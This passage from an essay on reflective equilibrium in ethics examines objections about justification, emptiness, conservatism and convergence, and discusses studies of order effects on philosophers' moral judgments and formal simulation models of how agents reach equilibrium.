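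Singer had proposed instead that we set aside all our particular moral judgments and look for self-evident principles, which Anna could have tried. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reply that abstract principles can also lead to abhorrent views, and are more likely to because common sense doesn't constrain them. This is a fair point about most people, but Anna lacks the common sense that would constrain her.

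Their defense is plausible, but it concedes most of Kelly and McGrath's point. If Anna's belief is unjustified after faultless reflection, then faultless reflection does not suffice for justified belief. She also doesn't understand why random killing is required, since it isn't required. Kauppinen and Hirvelä admit that reflective equilibrium cannot guarantee understanding, and claim only that we have no better way to seek it. Anna may be worse off than Bella in one respect. If Anna began with some decent judgments that conflicted with random killing, she may have given them up to reach equilibrium, while Bella still has hers and might one day take them seriously.

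### Is the method empty?

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium often respond to a criticism by making it part of the method. Singer argued in 2005 that many of our moral reactions evolved to suit circumstances that no longer exist, so we should not design theories to match them. Knight replies that anyone seeking wide equilibrium should consider Singer's argument and, if they find it compelling, give those reactions less weight.

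Singer had expected this reply. He does not object to an equilibrium wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks seeking one is no longer a distinctive way of doing ethics. Even a philosopher who derived everything from one indubitable principle could claim to be seeking such an equilibrium. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had complained in 1982 that wide equilibrium just returns us to the usual arguments about the merits of different theories, and so is "not a method in moral philosophy at all".

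McPherson makes the same objection. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust judgments about particular cases more than general principles, and about whether psychological research can discredit some of our judgments. Someone seeking wide equilibrium has to consider the reasonable arguments on every side, but the method does not determine which she should accept. McPherson thinks that requiring justified starting points would make this problem worse. Almost everyone who thinks that moral inquiry can succeed would agree to start from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways, but they disagree about which judgments and revisions are reasonable.

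Scanlon concedes that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct", because the method can take in what look like rival ways of justifying moral views. But he thinks the method still does not let us pick out a class of judgments before reflection and treat them as justified on some other basis, or exclude any class of considered judgments from the process. Judgments and principles of every kind have to compete on what he calls a level playing field. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry adds that the method cannot be compatible with everything, because several critics, including Brandt, have proposed ways of justifying moral views that are incompatible with it.

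Scanlon's answer shows that the method has some content, but Kelly and McGrath reject that content. The justified-judgment rule picks out some judgments before reflection and excludes some considered ones, including Bill's. On Scanlon's view, Bill's judgment starts on equal terms with all the others, and he may end up keeping it if he is sure enough of it. Scanlon can accept this, since he grants that conscientious reflection does not always justify its results. Because Bill's judgment is a considered one, a defender who wants to exclude it from the start has to explain what else is wrong with it.

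## How far reflection moves people, and whether they end in the same place

Knight trusts reflection to remove a judgment like Bill's, but critics have long doubted that it changes people's views that much. They suspect that a person who fits principles to her existing beliefs will end up believing nearly the same things.

Kelly and McGrath's version of this conservatism objection is that the method protects beliefs that a good method would correct. The objection can't be merely that the method fails to correct every bad starting point, because no method does that. Suppose someone grew up believing that people of low birth deserve less than others, and holds dozens of opinions that depend on this. If she settles every conflict by changing as little as possible, she will reject each good argument for equality she meets, because accepting it would mean giving up those dozens of opinions.

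### Conversion

DePaul answered this objection in 1993 by distinguishing a conservative version of the method from a radical one. In the conservative version, a person's initial judgments keep their priority, and she mostly resolves the conflicts among them. In the radical version, she may come to believe something that none of her initial judgments supported. For example, she might read Marx or Nietzsche and undergo a moral conversion, after which her old outlook seems wrong to her.

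DePaul thought that most defenders held the conservative version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, noting that Rawls allowed for "a radical shift" in a person's sense of justice and called even our firmest convictions provisional. Catherine Elgin, who defends reflective equilibrium as a general account of justification, takes a middle position. She gives initial judgments a presumption in their favor, though good reasons can overturn them. Without that presumption, a person could make her beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever did not fit.

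If the method permits conversions, it does not protect anyone's old beliefs, and the conservatism objection fails. But the new view may still be unreasonable, since the radical version permits a conversion from Bill's outlook to ours or the reverse.

DePaul also argued, in 1998 and 2006, that the method has no reasonable alternative. A person following a rival method would have to forgo reflection, leave some of her beliefs out of it, or believe something other than what it supports. Each of these seems irrational. His argument predates Kelly and McGrath's, but it bears on their proposal that people start only from judgments they are justified in holding. DePaul could say that this rule makes Bill's reflection incomplete. Kelly and McGrath could answer that Bill may think about his judgment for as long as he likes, provided he does not use it as evidence.

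Even if DePaul is right, he has shown only that the method is the best one available, which Kelly and McGrath can grant.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Reflection might also move people for bad reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they read about cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

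Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one, somebody flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody puts a person in its path, either by pushing him or by pulling a lever that drops him there. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

People who read about the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, or slightly good, while those who read about it second gave it 4.2, or slightly bad. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two acts. Of those who read about the switch first, 24% gave the switch and the push the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first.

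The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among ethics professors, 26% rated the two acts the same when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Other philosophers shifted less, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described as deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

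These choices may be less irrational than they look. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, the safe program is better than it seems. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that people would then have read the second scenario's wording the same way. In fact, people's choices in the second scenario moved towards those made under the opposite wording, as if their first answer had anchored them.

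Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue. Later studies have confirmed the findings about order, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

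This is awkward for Rawls, who took stability as one sign of a considered judgment. A person may sincerely report that her opinion is stable even though it would have been different if she had read two paragraphs in the other order. The finding does not show that reflective equilibrium fails to correct such errors, because a minute or two of thought is far less than a survey of all the rival principles and arguments. The results for principles were also mixed. In an earlier study, the order of the cases had affected whether philosophers accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this effect.

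The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that someone seeking wide equilibrium could learn about these biases from psychology and compensate for them. Merely knowing about them does not seem to help, since philosophers familiar with framing effects were still subject to them. She could work through the cases in both orders, but if she reached different verdicts, she would still have to decide which to keep.

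### One person with two equilibria

Even someone with no such biases might be able to reach more than one equilibrium. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe Oona, whose judgments about how to distribute goods conflict. She could restore coherence by adopting either a utilitarian principle, which favors the greatest total well-being, or a Rawlsian one, which gives priority to the worst off. Each principle would require her to give up different judgments. If neither fits her other beliefs better, it seems that she has two possible equilibria and cannot use the method to choose between them.

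Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which this happens. An agent in the model has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Three things make her position better:

- **Account:** her theory implies her commitments and nothing else.
- **Systematicity:** a few principles imply a lot.
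- **Faithfulness:** she has not abandoned many of her initial commitments.

A position's value is the weighted sum of its scores for account, systematicity and faithfulness. In the paper's examples, the weights are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 respectively. The agent picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

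One example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. An agent who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can either adopt sentence 1 as her principle, which requires her to reject 6 and drop 7, or adopt sentence 2, which requires her to reject 4 and drop 3. The two positions score the same, so the program picks between them at random. They contradict each other on four of the seven sentences and agree only in accepting sentence 5.

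The model also clarifies the dispute between critics, who say the method is too conservative, and defenders, who deny it. Beisbart and colleagues note that the answer depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. Descriptions of the method have rarely specified this weight.

Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached. Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single equilibrium, and ask whether different people would reach the same one.

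### Seventy heads in a hundred tosses

People who begin with very different opinions can end up agreeing if they share enough evidence. Kelly and McGrath illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. Suppose it is either fair or biased so that it lands heads 70% of the time. We can compare how likely the result is on each hypothesis:

(0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰) ÷ 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3,700

By Bayes' theorem, each observer should multiply her odds in favor of the bias by this number. Someone who began with odds of 1:1 ends up about 99.97% sure of the bias, and someone who began with odds of 1:9 ends up about 99.8% sure, so their disagreement has practically disappeared. But someone who gave the bias a probability of zero will still give it zero, however many times the coin is tossed.

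Kelly and McGrath think that reflective equilibrium has even less power to produce agreement. Both observers of the coin see the same tosses and agree about how likely each result would be if the coin were biased, so the theorem determines exactly how far each should move. Two people seeking reflective equilibrium may share all the arguments, but each tests them against her own judgments, which may be what they disagree about. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the method does not determine which to revise. So Bill and one of his critics could read the same books for years without either having to move towards the other.

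### Ten simulated philosophers

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model from Beisbart and colleagues to measure this. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He counted only the roughly half of runs that ended in full equilibrium, where the agent had reached the best available score and her theory implied all and only her commitments.

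Among those runs, 77% had only one possible result. But when each starting point in a pair led to a single equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of pairs. Agreement did increase in a looser sense, since 31% of the paired results were logically compatible, compared with 7% of the paired starting points.

Freivogel also examined whether the method would let people justify anything they liked. For 30 sets of logical relations, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. Typically, about 870 of them reached full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different equilibria. This fits DePaul's 2013 expectation that wide equilibrium would bring people to a small number of significantly different moral views rather than to one.

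When Freivogel raised the weight on faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.44 and lowered the weight on systematicity, the typical number of equilibria rose from 22 to 55, and the share of pairs reaching the same equilibrium fell from 27% to 15%. He thinks systematicity produces much of the agreement, because few theories are both simple and informative. He also thinks critics tend to overlook systematicity.

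This result moderately supports defenders of the method, but it does little to answer Kelly and McGrath's objection. In all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to at least one equilibrium, and so did its negation. If one of the sentences were "we are required to occasionally kill at random", some starting point would lead to an equilibrium that included it. The model also gives the sentences no content and no credibility of their own, so we cannot use it to judge whether the 22 surviving positions are reasonable.

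Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) uses a different model and reaches a more pessimistic result. Its agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. For some cases, the agent has an intuition that she should accept or reject the case. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can ignore the intuition, change the central case, change the limit, or postpone the decision.

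In groups of ten agents who started from different principles, nearly all reached different equilibria. Agents who started from the same principle diverged less, but they still often diverged. They did so more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. The groups came close to full agreement only when their members also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, and ranked the features of cases in the same way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that Kelly and McGrath were right to expect divergence but wrong to attribute it only to different starting points.

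Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model may exaggerate the problem, because its agents never reconsider a case once they have classified it, so an early choice restricts all the later ones. They adopted this rule to guarantee that each agent would reach equilibrium, and argue that a more realistic model would make agreement even harder. That seems doubtful, because people who could revisit their early decisions might reverse some of the chance differences that separated them. The agents in both studies also never talk to each other, and conversation might bring them together or drive them further apart.

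### Whether realists need agreement

Rawls thought that objective moral truths would require enough agreement among people in wide equilibrium, and the philosopher Michael Smith likewise holds that moral realism requires rational people to converge. On their view, if people who followed the method faultlessly continued to disagree, that would be evidence that there are no moral truths.

Kelly and McGrath disagree because, in their view, minimal realism is a claim about what is true and does not imply that everyone who reasons well will discover it. For example, it either rained on a particular hillside one morning ten thousand years ago or it did not, even if the surviving evidence would never lead rational people to agree.

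David Lewis combined reflective equilibrium with realism. He thought that philosophers should bring their opinions into equilibrium, and that careful philosophers might reach different equilibria. If one concludes that there is no god and another that there are many, both may have followed the method correctly, but at least one of them is wrong about the facts.

Divergence is arguably a greater threat to constructivists, who cannot simply say, as realists can, that one of the parties is wrong. But realists may still worry about the method, since one might expect a good way of investigating a subject to move careful investigators toward agreement over time.

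### Finding out where the other person went wrong

Scanlon advises a person who finds that someone else has reached a different equilibrium to find out why. The other person may have started from different considered judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. For each difference, she should ask which of them made the better decision and whether she should change her mind. If she can't fault either of them, Scanlon thinks she may conclude that both views are equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism, and a minimal realist can accept it as long as they add that two contradictory views can't both be true, even if both are justified.

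Freivogel similarly suggests that people who reach very different results should doubt whether they have reached equilibrium, and should keep revising. This is sensible, but it does not guarantee agreement, because each person will judge the others' decisions from their own point of view.

Kelly and McGrath raise a further difficulty for someone whose reflective equilibrium differs from another person's. Suppose she traces the disagreement to the other person's starting point, which contained many judgments she now considers false. If errors at the start are enough to discredit his equilibrium, they discredit hers too, because she also began with many judgments she now considers false. Otherwise she would not have had to revise so much.

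She could reply that she has corrected her errors and he has not. But she is using her present view to decide what counts as an error, and he can use his to say the same about her. To break the tie, she needs a reason to think her starting judgments were more credible than his, other than that they led to her present view.
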